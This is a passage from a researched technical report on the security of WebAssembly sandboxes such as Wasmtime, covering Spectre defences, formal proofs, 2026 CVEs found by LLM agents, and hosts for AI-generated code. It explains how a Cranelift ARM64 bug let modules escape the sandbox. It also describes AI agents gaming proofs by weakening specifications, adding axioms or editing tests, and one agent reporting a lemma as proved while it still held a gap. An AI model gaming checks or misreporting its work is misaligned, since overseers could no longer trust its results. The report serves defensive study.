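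Wasmtime's default memories don't need this protection because they rely on guard regions instead of bounds checks. For hosts that use explicit checks, the developers decided in 2020 to turn the protection on by default and warned of a small slowdown, according to a discussion published by the Bytecode Alliance (2020). The protection also helped against an ordinary compiler bug. The ARM64 escape that came to light in 2026 worked only if the host had disabled either these mitigations or the use of hardware faults as traps, the security feed CraftedSignal reports.

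Wasmtime's list has no general defence against mispredicted computed calls and returns. The developers had considered hardware features that restrict where jumps may land, but an Arm engineer pointed out on the project's issue tracker that these features work by raising an exception, which most processors don't do during speculation. Intel has since confirmed that its version also works during speculation on some current processors. A host that needs protection from determined attackers therefore can't rely on Wasmtime's defaults alone, and it is still more cautious to run customers who don't trust each other in separate processes.

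### Proving that secrets don't leak

The usual sandbox proof follows one run of a program and shows that no step breaks a rule. Proving that a sandbox doesn't leak secrets requires comparing two runs with different secrets, because an observation reveals a secret only if it would change when the secret changed. The proof also needs a machine model that includes the instructions a processor executes speculatively after a wrong prediction.

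Cauligi, Guarnieri and colleagues (2022), in *A Turning Point for Verified Spectre Sandboxing*, define such a model for a small assembly language. The processor's guesses come from an *oracle*, a function that may predict any destination allowed by the assumptions about the hardware. Each step also produces observations. Depending on how powerful the attacker is, these can be the addresses of memory accesses, those addresses and the program's path, or even every value loaded. In simplified form, protection from breakouts means:

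> For every permitted oracle, a program produces the same observations from any two starting states that have the same data inside the sandbox, even if the data outside differs.

Suppose the host's key is 42 in one state and 99 in the other. If a module speculatively loads the key, the loaded values differ and the module fails the test. This definition uses the strongest kind of observation because a malicious module could reveal any value it loads.

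Poisoning needs another definition because the victim may have good reason to use its own secrets:

> If two starting states produce the same observations without speculation, they also produce the same observations with it.

This allows only leaks that the program would have caused anyway. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea, under the name speculative non-interference, and extends the analysis to leaks that arise only when several kinds of prediction interact.

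Cauligi and colleagues applied their definitions to strict Swivel and found, using short pen-and-paper arguments, that both Swivel-SFI and Swivel-CET prevent breakouts under the stated assumptions. They could not show that Swivel-SFI prevents poisoning. Clearing the processor's records stops an attacker from steering its guesses, but the processor can still guess wrongly by chance, and their model doesn't distinguish chance errors from steered ones. They could show that Swivel-CET prevents poisoning only for leaks through the data cache, because a secret already in a register can still determine which branch the program takes.

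Baumann, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *Triosecuris*, although not for Wasm. They criticise the 2022 model's treatment of returns as unrealistic, and they give the attacker full control of the processor's predictions within the limits that the hardware enforces. Their compiler stores the intended destination in a register before each computed call, and every function compares this with its own address. If the two differ, which can happen only after the processor mispredicts, the code sets a flag and from then on substitutes constants for memory addresses and other values that could leak. Conditional branches and returns have similar checks.

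Baumann and colleagues proved in Rocq that a protected program leaks no more with speculation than the original did without it. In principle, this theorem could extend an ordinary sandbox proof to cover speculation. If a module never reads outside its sandbox, the data there can't affect what an attacker observes when the module runs without speculation. The theorem would then imply that the protected module can't leak that data through speculation either.

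The proof covers only small languages and an idealised processor, and the group has not yet built the method into a real compiler. The group expects its additions to add little overhead, but the technique it builds on already slows programs by about 150%. The guarantee also applies only to whole programs, while a Wasm module runs alongside a host that may lack the same protection. No machine-checked proof of this kind appears to cover a production Wasm compiler.

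### Constant-time code

Cryptographic programs can also leak secrets without speculation. If a program takes one branch when a bit of a key is 0 and a slower one when it is 1, its running time reveals the bit. Programmers avoid this by writing *constant-time* code, in which secrets never affect branches, memory addresses or the inputs of instructions whose speed varies, such as division.

CT-Wasm, which Watt and colleagues presented in 2019, adds this rule to Wasm's type system. It gives secret integers their own types, and validation rejects any module that uses one as a memory index or branch condition. Watt and colleagues proved in Isabelle that programs passing these checks are constant-time. The proof covers only the language, so a compiler could still turn a safe selection between two values into a branch, and a processor could still execute code speculatively. *SNIP* (2024) addresses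 both concerns for cryptographic code by studying when compiler transformations preserve constant-time security under speculation.

All of these models assume that memory keeps what the program stored. Rowhammer attacks violate this assumption by accessing some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Untrusted code can therefore change the host's data even if every access it makes is inside the sandbox. Preventing this is mainly a job for the hardware.

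### Using up the host's resources

An endless loop doesn't violate any of the confinement theorems described so far. vWasm's theorem requires the state to be safe after any number of steps, and a loop that does nothing meets that requirement. Wasm's progress theorem requires only that a valid program has finished, trapped or can take another step. The host therefore has to limit running time separately.

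Wasmtime offers two ways to limit how long a program runs. With *fuel*, the host gives the program a budget, and the compiled code counts the instructions it executes. With *epoch interruption*, the host regularly increases a shared counter, and the compiled code compares it with a deadline at the start of each function and on each pass through a loop. Epochs slow the program down less because the code only reads and compares a number. With fuel, however, the same program with the same input stops at the same point every time, whereas the point at which an epoch deadline stops it depends on how fast the machine is running.

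*Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) argues that fuel is unsuitable for long-running servers because stopping a program mid-task may disrupt the service. This objection is weaker for hosts that configure Wasmtime to pause the program and resume it later. The study also raises a more serious problem, which is that a module can cause work in the runtime or operating system that doesn't count towards its limits. For example, neither fuel nor epoch checks run during a slow host call.

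Memory needs limits too. A program with an ordinary 32-bit memory can request up to 4 GiB, so a hundred of them could request 400 GiB. The Wasm standard lets a host refuse these requests, so a limit doesn't conflict with the proofs about the language.

Deep recursion can use up the stack. Wasmtime checks for this and stops the offending program. It also puts guard pages next to the stack in case the check fails. These prevent memory corruption, but hitting one aborts the whole host process, causing an outage for every customer whose code is running in it.

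Programs can also exhaust a host through host calls. NVD's *CVE-2026-27204 Detail*, published in February 2026, reports that Wasmtime's WASI implementation did not limit the resources that programs could request. According to OSV's *JLSEC-2026-1352*, there were many separate routes, so fixing one would not have solved the problem. Some could crash the host, while others slowed it by keeping too much memory in use. Tenable's *CVE-2026-27204* explains that the corrected releases of older versions leave the new limits off by default to avoid breaking existing programs, so hosts on those versions must set the limits themselves. Only Wasmtime 42 and later have safe defaults.

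Bugs of this kind have continued to appear. On 29 October 2026, stack.watch listed one that affected hosts using WASI 0.3. A program could crash the host by reading or writing zero bytes at an invalid address, which caused a panic, Rust's way of stopping when something has gone wrong.

No published theorem appears to cover Wasmtime's fuel or epoch checks, though part of the proof looks feasible with existing methods. A checker like VeriWasm already builds a graph of each function's possible paths, so it could confirm that every loop and every function entry includes a check. The proof would also have to bound the work between checks, which is harder because a single Wasm instruction can fill an entire memory. Host calls would need their own limits, and the theorem would have to assume that the operating system gives the host enough processor time to advance the epoch counter.

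## What did the 2026 search for Wasmtime bugs show about the proofs?

On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers published twelve security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. They had found eleven of the bugs themselves in a three-week search using agents based on large language models. Two of those eleven were critical sandbox escapes, which brought the project's all-time total of critical advisories to four. One escape came from Cranelift's ARM64 lowering rules, which researchers had formally verified.

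### How the search worked

Developers from Mozilla, Akamai and F5 ran the search with researchers at the University of California, San Diego. According to the Bytecode Alliance, agents first read Wasmtime's source code for possible flaws, covering its different compilers and types of processor. They then tried to confirm each suspected bug by producing an exploit or a test that triggered it. This second step matters because language models can write convincing reports of bugs that don't exist, and a test module that reads the host's memory confirms the bug without anyone having to judge whether the report is plausible.

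The group concentrated on the code where mistakes are most dangerous: the two compilers, Cranelift and Winch, and the parts of the runtime that use unsafe Rust. Winch is the baseline compiler, which compiles quickly but does little optimisation. Cranelift is the default, so hosts have to select Winch.

The agents found fewer new security bugs after the first week and none after the second. Bugs found later in the year suggest that these agents had found all they could with the prompts they were given, rather than that few bugs remained.

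The twelfth advisory covers a memory error in version 43.0.0 that a user, Flavio Castelli, came across independently of the search. Only the host's own code could trigger it.

### Where the bugs were

| Layer | Bugs | Severity (out of 10) | Existing proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch | 4 | 9.0, 6.1, 5.9, 2.3 | None on any processor |
| Cranelift on ARM64 | 1 | 9.0 | Lowering rules verified, but in an older version |
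| Cranelift on x86-64 | 1 | 4.1 | None for the instruction involved |
| Component-model strings | 3 | 6.9, 6.1, 5.9 | None |
| Component-model flags | 1 | 5.6 | None |
| Pooling allocator | 1 | 2.3 | None |

Ten of the eleven bugs were in code that no proof had ever covered. Keeping the existing proofs up to date would therefore have prevented at most one bug, although that bug was one of the two critical ones.

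Winch produces machine code without using Cranelift's lowering rules, so the tools that verify those rules don't cover it. Winch's critical bug let a module access host memory outside the sandbox. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package*, there is a working demonstration on ARM64, and the same wrong assumption exists in theory on x86-64. The other three Winch bugs affected instructions that grow, fill or measure tables, and one of them could reveal data from the host's stack.

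The string bugs arose when Wasmtime converted text passing from one component to another. In one case, it compared the number of two-byte units in a UTF-16 string, rather than the number of bytes, with the space left in the sandbox's memory. A string of 100 units takes up 200 bytes, so if it started 100 bytes before the end of the memory, it would pass the check and the host would read 100 bytes past the end.

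Another string bug involved the callback described earlier, in which the runtime asks the receiving component to allocate memory for a string. Wasmtime didn't check the address it got back before writing to it, so a hostile component could make the host write as far as 4 GiB from the start of the component's memory. Wasmtime's developers had a fuzzer for strings, but it only tested whether valid strings arrived correctly. The Bytecode Alliance thinks a fuzzer for invalid strings could have found all three bugs, so ordinary testing might have been enough.

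The pooling allocator saves time by reusing the same memory for one sandbox after another. In certain configurations it failed to reset that memory, so a program could read data left by the previous one. A similar leak in the same allocator was discovered in 2022. Proofs about compiled code can't rule out this kind of bug, because the second program reads only its own linear memory, which still holds the first program's data.

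The x86-64 bug in Cranelift was much less serious. On processors with the SSE3 feature turned off, one vector instruction read eight bytes more than it needed. This could crash the host in some configurations, but the extra bytes never reached the sandboxed program. Arrival checks the size of each read, so it could probably catch such a bug if someone extended it to x86-64 vector instructions.

### CVE-2026-34971

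The critical Cranelift bug was CVE-2026-34971. On ARM64, a single instruction can shift an index left, add it to a base address, and access memory at the resulting address. The instruction supports only certain shifts, so Cranelift's rule for using it had to check the shift amount. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the full advisory, the check used the wrong mask, so the rule could also match shifts it should not have matched.

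For example, a mask that kept only the lowest five bits would make a shift of 34 look like a shift of 2. With an index of 2^30, the two shifts give very different offsets in 64-bit arithmetic:

```
shift by 34    2^64, which wraps around to 0
shift by 2     2^32 = 4 GiB
```

The program's bounds check would use the first result, 0, and pass because 0 is a valid index. The read or write would then use the second result and land 4 GiB past the start of the memory. An attacker who could make the checked address differ from the one accessed this way could read and write arbitrary host memory.

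The 2026 bug affected only 64-bit memories, which rely on explicit bounds checks. It resembles CVE-2023-26489, an x86-64 bug in which Cranelift also mishandled a shifted index.

Hosts with default settings were safe from the escape because Wasmtime's Spectre mitigations are on by default, and with them on, Cranelift never generates the pattern that the faulty rule matched. Telling Wasmtime not to use hardware faults as traps automatically turns the mitigations off, which left some hosts exposed. The default protection was partly luck, since the mitigations were designed to prevent speculative leaks.

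The conditions for an attack may also explain why the published severity scores differ. The Bytecode Alliance rates the bug 9.0 (critical), while GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) lists 7.8 (high) under CVSS 3.1, an older version of the scoring system.

### A proof of an older compiler

The bug entered Cranelift in version 32.0.0, eleven major versions before the one current during the search. Researchers had verified the ARM64 lowering rules but had not updated their model for the changes in 32.0.0. After the search, they and Wasmtime's developers updated the model, and verification detected the same bug that the agents had found.

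This is good evidence for the method. None of the eleven bugs contradicted a published theorem, and the solver found the faulty rule as soon as it had the right version to check. The people updating the model already knew about the bug, which could have influenced which rules they updated first. But that knowledge wouldn't have helped the solver, which checks every possible input to a rule. Running the same check when a developer first proposed the change would probably have kept the bug out of releases.

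The proof did not help hosts, though. Someone running Wasmtime 40 on an ARM64 server was using an unverified rule in a compiler that its developers described as formally verified. An old proof can even do harm if it leads developers or users to check the code less carefully. There is no sign that this happened with Cranelift, but the Bytecode Alliance concluded that verification has to be tied much more closely to the compiler's development.

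The agents had an advantage because they read the current source code, so nobody had to maintain a separate model of the compiler for them. But they couldn't establish that any rule was free of bugs, since a search that finds nothing may have missed something. The two methods work well together because agents can search the many parts of Wasmtime that have no proof, and verification can determine whether individual rules have bugs.

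Cranelift's x86-64 back end had neither of the two critical bugs, even though Arrival's proofs don't cover it. This is weak evidence about the value of verification, because the x86-64 and ARM64 back ends differ in other ways. Production systems have mostly used x86-64, so it has received the most scrutiny. Google's OSS-Fuzz service also fuzzes it continuously, but has no ARM64 machines. Developers fuzz the ARM64 compilers only occasionally, when making changes that affect them. They don't know whether continuous fuzzing would have found the ARM64 bugs.

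### What the developers promised to change

In April the Bytecode Alliance promised to speed up work on automatically verifying every change to a lowering rule. By early December 2026, neither the Alliance nor Arrival's developers appeared to have announced that these checks were running. Until they are, another rule could change without anyone rerunning the proof.

Most of the other plans were about testing. Wasmtime's developers said they would look for a way to fuzz ARM64 continuously and asked for a company to provide the machines. No announcement of such a service appears to have followed. The developers also wanted their fuzzers to check that invalid operations trap, which they have found much harder than checking that valid programs give the right results.

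Wasmtime's developers will make searches with language models a permanent part of the project. Any new feature they want to support at the highest level, "tier 1", must go through one. They also planned to add the Wasmtime-specific parts of their search system to the public repository and to find a provider for continuous scanning.

The search used techniques from a similar effort at Mozilla to find bugs in Firefox, whose SpiderMonkey engine also compiles Wasm. The Bytecode Alliance said it would apply what it learned to its other projects.

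### File access bugs after April

Security releases continued throughout the year. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026) announced the first, which fixed a moderate-severity bug that let a program crash the host by requesting an enormous table.

A more serious bug followed in May. Crichton (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, announced the fix for a flaw in WASI that let programs bypass a ban on writing to files. A program with read-only access to a directory's files could still open one in "truncate" mode, which deletes the file's contents. OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) explains that this worked when the host had also granted full permissions for the directory itself.

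Another WASI bug let programs escape their directory. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists fixes in version 47.0.4 and three older release lines.

WaVe's theorem rules out this second kind of bug in WaVe's own code. It might not rule out the truncation bug, because WaVe's path policy limits which files a program can reach, not what it may do to them.

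### Programs too large for the compiler

In October, Wasmtime's developers disclosed two more critical sandbox escapes, each with a severity score of 9.9. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the developers knew of no attacks using either bug. Both bugs were in Cranelift, and one affected every type of processor, including x86-64.

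That bug, CVE-2026-115889, came from the way Cranelift numbers the values in a function. It stores each number in a fixed amount of space. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) explains that a sufficiently large or specially written function could make the number overflow without warning. Cranelift would then use one value in place of another and generate the wrong code, which an attacker might be able to control. Wasmtime 43.0.0 had removed the problem before the April advisories, but version 36, which was still supported, remained vulnerable until October.

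The other bug, CVE-2026-115893, affected only ARM64. If a jump table had more than about 256,000 entries, Cranelift produced a branch to the wrong address, which could let a module jump to arbitrary code (OffSeq, 2026). The limit probably comes from ARM64's conditional branches, which can reach only about 1 MiB in either direction. A table with 262,144 four-byte entries takes up exactly 1 MiB.

The agents in the April search missed CVE-2026-115893, a critical sandbox escape that was already in the Wasmtime compiler they had concentrated on. They stopped finding new security bugs after two weeks, though at least this one remained. According to The Hacker News, ARM64 hosts that installed the April fixes were still vulnerable to it six months later.

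A related problem appeared on 4 December. OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) lists a bug in which the distances stored in various jump instructions could overflow at the ends of their range. It affected every version of Wasmtime before the developers fixed it in 51.0.1 and three older release lines. OffSeq gives it a severity score of 9.8, although its account of what an attacker could do is machine-generated and gives few details.

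In all three bugs, a number becomes too large for the space the compiler has set aside for it. Arrival would not have caught them even if its model had been up to date. It verifies one translation at a time and assumes that Cranelift correctly tracks which value is which, so an overflow in the numbering is outside its proofs. It also lacks the specifications for jumps and conditional branches that Stanisic had looked for. Fuzzers are unlikely to find such bugs either, because they usually generate small programs.

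A checker that reads the finished machine code would be more likely to catch a wrong jump. VeriWasm followed each branch to its actual destination in Lucet's output, but Wasmtime has no such checker.

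## What do the proofs cost to write and keep current?

Wasmtime's developers once tried to adapt VeriWasm to Cranelift's current output but decided it would take too much work. Other proofs about sandboxes took experts months or years to write, and then the software they covered changed or went out of use. With AI agents, writing and updating machine-checked proofs has recently become much less work.

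### What each project spent

CompCert, whose figures come from AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, is the usual point of comparison for large proofs. The sandbox projects were smaller, largely because they set out to prove less:

| Project | Effort or size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Six person-years, 100,000 lines of Coq | Proof that compiled code behaves as the C program does |
| RockSalt | About 10,000 lines of Coq | Proof that a checker accepts only safe 32-bit x86 code |
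| VeriWasm | About 3,000 lines of Rust, plus a Coq proof of the analysis | Checker for Lucet's optimised code |
| vWasm | About two person-years, over 15,000 lines | Compiler with a proof that its output stays in the sandbox |
| rWasm | About one person-month | Compiler that produces faster code, with no proof |
| WaVe | 5,907 lines of runtime code and proof | Proof that WASI host calls obey a safety policy |
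| LFI | About 20 handwritten lines of logic, 40 hours on a 160-core machine | Proof that the ARM64 checker is sound |
| Arrival | 2.6 times fewer handwritten specifications than earlier methods needed | Proofs of 10,807 ARM64 translation paths |

vWasm and rWasm make the fairest comparison because the same group built both. According to slides by Bosamiya and colleagues, vWasm took about 24 times as long to build as rWasm. The extra work produced a theorem about machine code that doesn't depend on the Rust compiler. Only about 3,500 of vWasm's lines deal with sandboxing. rWasm's code runs faster, and rWasm can target other processors with no extra work because the Rust compiler already supports them.

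For WaVe, the number of lines a reviewer must read matters more than the total. It has 1,357 trusted lines, 610 of which define what the theorem means.

LFI and Arrival reduce human work by automating more of it. McLoughlin and colleagues report that automation helped with 60% of Arrival's specifications. This approach suits questions that a solver can settle one instruction or rule at a time, but it would not have been enough for vWasm's theorem, which covers whole programs.

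### Which of them still work?

RockSalt's proof no longer passes because later changes to the x86 model broke it and nobody has fixed it, according to the GoNative project's *CPUmodels* repository, which contains the proof. The maintainers last used Coq 8.5pl2, from 2016. They also hadn't tested the C version of the checker "for a while", and building it requires the source code of Native Client, which Google has retired.

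PLSysSec's VeriWasm repository offers version 0.1.0, which is for code from Lucet. Johnson and colleagues made no changes to WaVe's public repository between October 2023 and at least April 2025. As of April 2026, the vWasm group's list of projects showed no change to vWasm's repository since August 2022, the month its paper appeared. The list also showed a February 2026 update to rWasm, the group's compiler without a proof.

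None of these is a proved Wasm sandbox that a company could adopt today without taking over its maintenance. vWasm comes closest to complete, but it supports only x86-64 and fixed-size memories, and its code runs several times slower than Wasmtime's. WaVe could serve programs that use WASI 0.1, but its proof holds only if another tool has already confined them. LFI is the most practical choice for native code because LLVM's developers maintain it, although its proof doesn't yet cover LLVM's version.

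CompCert shows that a proof can stay in use for much longer. In March 2026, the CompCert project reported that its compiler had been qualified for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software could count their use of a compiler towards certification. AbsInt did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus, and the project called it a "huge effort". CompCert has customers who need its proof, whereas the sandbox projects were mostly research prototypes whose developers moved on after publishing.

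### Why a proof goes out of date

A theorem about a program does not become false when someone changes the program. It just stops applying to the version that people run. For a sandbox, at least three things can change:

- **The compiler.** A new optimisation may produce code that a checker doesn't recognise, and a new lowering rule has no proof. Cranelift's ARM64 escape got through because the researchers' model described an older version.
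- **The instructions.** RockSalt covered 32-bit x86 without floating-point arithmetic, and Arrival covered the integer, floating-point and memory operations of Wasm 1.0. Programs have since begun to use vector instructions and 64-bit memories.
- **The interface.** WaVe implements WASI 0.1, and its proof doesn't cover the asynchronous calls of WASI 0.3.

A new version of a proof assistant can reject a proof that an older version accepted, even if the argument is sound.

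What a proof covers affects how quickly it goes out of date. LFI's proof, for example, remains valid after any change to LLVM's optimiser. But even a small edit to the source can invalidate a proof about a finished executable, because it can move every function to a new address.

### What AI agents have proved

In 2026 several teams used AI agents to write proofs that would previously have taken experts years. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's then-new coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a person as "project manager". People still have that role, but the projects are now much larger.

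The projects most relevant to sandboxing are SafeJIT (the JavaScript engine described earlier) and a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves that xv6's kernel keeps its internal data consistent whatever programs its users run. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The proof took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. The work found 11 bugs in xv6.

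About 41,000 lines of that proof show that arbitrary user programs run safely when the processor's page tables confine them. This is the hardware counterpart of a sandbox theorem, and the agents proved it for a kernel that wasn't designed for verification. The proof doesn't show that one process can't learn another's secrets. The xv6 kernel is also far smaller than Linux and other systems that Wasm hosts run on.

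SafeJIT has about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean. Ebner wrote 182 prompts, and 68 of them were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" The most important one came on the fifth day, when Ebner noticed that the agent wasn't using separation logic, the method that had worked for xv6. The agent then had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave much more guidance, typing about 160,000 words of prompts, but they were also building the framework that SafeJIT later drew on.

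Other projects have applied agents to a wider range of software:

- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of the result in the title.
- Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, proved 16,700 lines of Rust cryptography safe and correct with 237,000 lines of Lean.
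- Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports directing agents for five weeks on a chain of proofs that runs from an application through a verified compiler to a processor design sent for manufacture.

Compilers seem well suited to this approach because many of their stages need similar proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Paraskevopoulou suggests that an expert design the proof for one stage and a model adapt it to related ones. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) notes that a model proved one compiler stage in days, with human guidance but no human-written code.

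In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), automated tactics and agents proved all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 competitive-programming problems from a benchmark. The benchmark supplied both the code and the specifications, so the result shows how well the tactics and agents found proofs but doesn't test whether they could decide what to prove.

Agents can also handle very hard mathematics. Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). That proof followed known mathematics, but Anthropic's new results on lattice cryptography in November 2026 also came with proofs checked in Lean. So the difficulty of the reasoning is unlikely to be the main obstacle to proving a Wasm compiler safe.

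### Can agents keep a proof current?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured this directly. Their theorem is about one particular executable, so every change to xv6's source meant updating the proof. They did this 26 times and could measure the time for 25 of the updates:

| | Agent time |
|---|---|
| Fastest update | 2 minutes |
| Median update | 35 minutes |
| Slowest update | 12.2 hours |
| All 25 together | 39.5 hours |

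The total was 1.8% of the agents' working time on the project. Most updates were mechanical because functions had moved but still did the same thing. The slowest update came when a new check in the source changed the specification and most of the kernel's addresses also moved.

Three changes to the processor model took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours. The first took longest because it affected the proofs about page tables. RockSalt's proof, by contrast, has stayed broken after this kind of change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had an agent translate the whole development from Rocq to Lean, which took some supervision but far less than the original work. The Lean version is half as long and takes about a fifth of the time to check.

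SafeJIT's design makes updates easier. Its code generators are compiled separately, so changing one doesn't change the others' machine code, and its proofs use symbolic addresses that still work if functions move. Ebner ported the engine and its proof from RISC-V to x86-64 in 11 days, although the x86-64 compiler has fewer optimisations.

These results suggest that an agent could probably repair RockSalt's 10,000 lines of proof or update Arrival's model whenever a lowering rule changes. No one appears to have published an attempt at either, or to have published work that used agents to prove anything about Wasmtime's own code.

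Verifying all of Cranelift would take much more work. Cranelift has about 200,000 lines of code, roughly 30 times as many as SafeJIT or xv6. At SafeJIT's ratio of 75 lines of proof to each line of code, the proof would need 15 million lines. That is a little more than the 13 million in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so size alone no longer rules out such a proof. The estimate is very rough because Cranelift optimises far more than SafeJIT, and Ebner expects an optimising compiler to take more effort.

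The proofs' assumptions would also need care. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) explains that the proofs from Anthropic and Theorem show that code doesn't crash when run from any of 239 entry points to a library, but only for inputs within stated limits. A proof about Cranelift that limited program size could miss the critical bugs disclosed in October 2026, which required unusually large functions or jump tables.

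### Who checks the specification?

A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem people needed. Suppose a specification defines a sandbox's memory by a start address and a size, and the size mistakenly covers the whole process. Every access to the host's data then counts as safe. The proof still succeeds, and it is probably easier to write than a proof of the correct theorem.

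An agent might make such a change deliberately if its goal is to get a proof accepted. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) lists ways to do this, such as weakening a specification until it is trivial, adding a convenient axiom, editing the tests or exploiting a bug in the proof checker. In a less deliberate error, one of SafeJIT's agents reported a lemma as proved when it still contained `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing proof, and fixed it in the next step. At each milestone, Ebner checked that the proof contained no such gaps, relied only on the expected axioms and still had the same theorem statement.

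People don't have to read the proof, which saves a lot of work. Agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines in total, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem depends on only 4,627 lines of their own definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of processor model. An error in either can undermine the result. VeriWasm's mistake about signed numbers was an error of this kind.

Tests can find some of these errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on their model, on an emulator and on two RISC-V processors, and found 35 discrepancies. Their model of the disk, for example, completed requests in order, while the emulator could reorder them. Another test showed that a real processor can keep running old instructions after a program has overwritten them. The same issue had caused a bug in SafeJIT and matters for any Wasm runtime that compiles and runs code on such a processor.

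AI can also help with specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. Ebner's second agent took only minutes to find the two unrealistic assumptions in SafeJIT's model. But those tasks had fairly clear right answers. Ho and colleagues worked from published cryptographic standards and still needed experts to design and review the formal versions.

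Sandboxes have no single standard for what a proof must guarantee. vWasm's theorem allows a program to loop forever, while Wasmtime's developers treat a loop that escapes a configured limit as a vulnerability. Before asking an agent for a proof, a host's developers have to decide whether it must show that such limits hold, and whether it should also cover the functions they have added themselves and leaks through timing.

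## How well do these runtimes serve as hosts for AI-generated code?

AI agents routinely write programs and run them, often before anyone has read the code. The host must contain this untrusted code, as a browser must contain a plugin, but AI-generated code usually needs more from its host. A plugin may need only some memory and a few functions to call. An agent analysing a spreadsheet typically writes Python that depends on packages such as NumPy and pandas, which contain a lot of compiled C. The code may also need files, network access, several threads or a GPU.

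The host can't know all of these needs in advance. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code, mainly for data analysis and debugging. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after its first step, because it chose each step after seeing the result of the last one. One agent rated the sentiment of product reviews, then loaded more packages to plot the reviews, and later another to group them by topic.

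### Running Python in Wasm

A compiler can translate a Rust or C program directly into Wasm. Python is harder because a Python program can create new code as it runs, so it needs an interpreter throughout (Willison, 2026, *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*). Developers therefore compile the interpreter to Wasm. The host loads it into a sandbox and passes it the script as text.

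Pyodide, which does this with the standard Python interpreter, runs mainly in browsers. According to *Pluot* (2026), its developers estimate that Python code runs three to five times slower in Pyodide than natively. In 2024, Pyodide's documentation listed a first startup time of 4 to 5 seconds in a browser. The developers have been working to narrow the gap with native speed, and Chatham listed recent progress among the topics of a talk for EuroPython 2026.

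*Bringing Managed Language Support to WebAssembly with External Library Linking* (2026) reports that two Python libraries ran 449 and 689 times slower in WasmEdge, another Wasm runtime, than they did natively. This slowdown is so much larger than Pyodide's that most of it probably comes from the particular setup tested.

Pyodide can't run programs that need threads, raw network sockets or the ability to start other programs, according to its *FAQ*, although there are substitutes for common HTTP libraries. Packages with C or C++ code usually work once someone has built them for Wasm, though some need changes. WASI has no standard GPU interface, which rules out much machine-learning work.

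The supply of packages is improving. Pyodide's maintainers used to build and host more than 300 packages themselves. The Python community then accepted *PEP 783*, a standard for packaging Wasm builds. Since June 2026, package authors have been able to publish these builds on PyPI, Python's public package index (Willison 2026, *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*).

Willison wanted a sandbox for an AI agent in a server-side Python program. Pyodide didn't support this, so he used MicroPython, a small interpreter designed for microcontrollers. The compiled module is 362 KB and runs in Wasmtime with a memory limit and a fuel budget. But MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library and can't load packages such as pandas. Willison calls the result an alpha version and doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk.

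Running an interpreter has one security advantage, because an attacker who controls the script doesn't control the Wasm module. Several of the Cranelift escapes described earlier needed a module with unusual contents, such as an enormous jump table, and a script can't add instructions to an interpreter that the host has already compiled. A checker like VeriWasm would also need to check the interpreter only once, however many scripts it runs.

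This advantage shrinks if the agent can install packages, because a package with compiled code brings in new Wasm that an attacker may have written. The script can also make any host call that the interpreter offers, with any arguments.

### What AI products use

The large AI companies mostly use other kinds of sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three:

- On claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the program and the host's own.
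- Claude Code, which works on a developer's computer, uses the operating system's own restrictions: Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.
- Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agents' work in isolated environments such as virtual machines. The sandboxes that OpenAI hosts have 4 GB of memory by default and 16 GB at most. In Wasm, jobs that use more than 4 GB would need the slower 64-bit memories. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses Seatbelt on macOS and two Linux kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default when it runs locally.

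Specialist products vary more in how they isolate code. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five, none of which uses Wasm. E2B, for example, runs code in small virtual machines called Firecracker microVMs, and Daytona uses ordinary containers.

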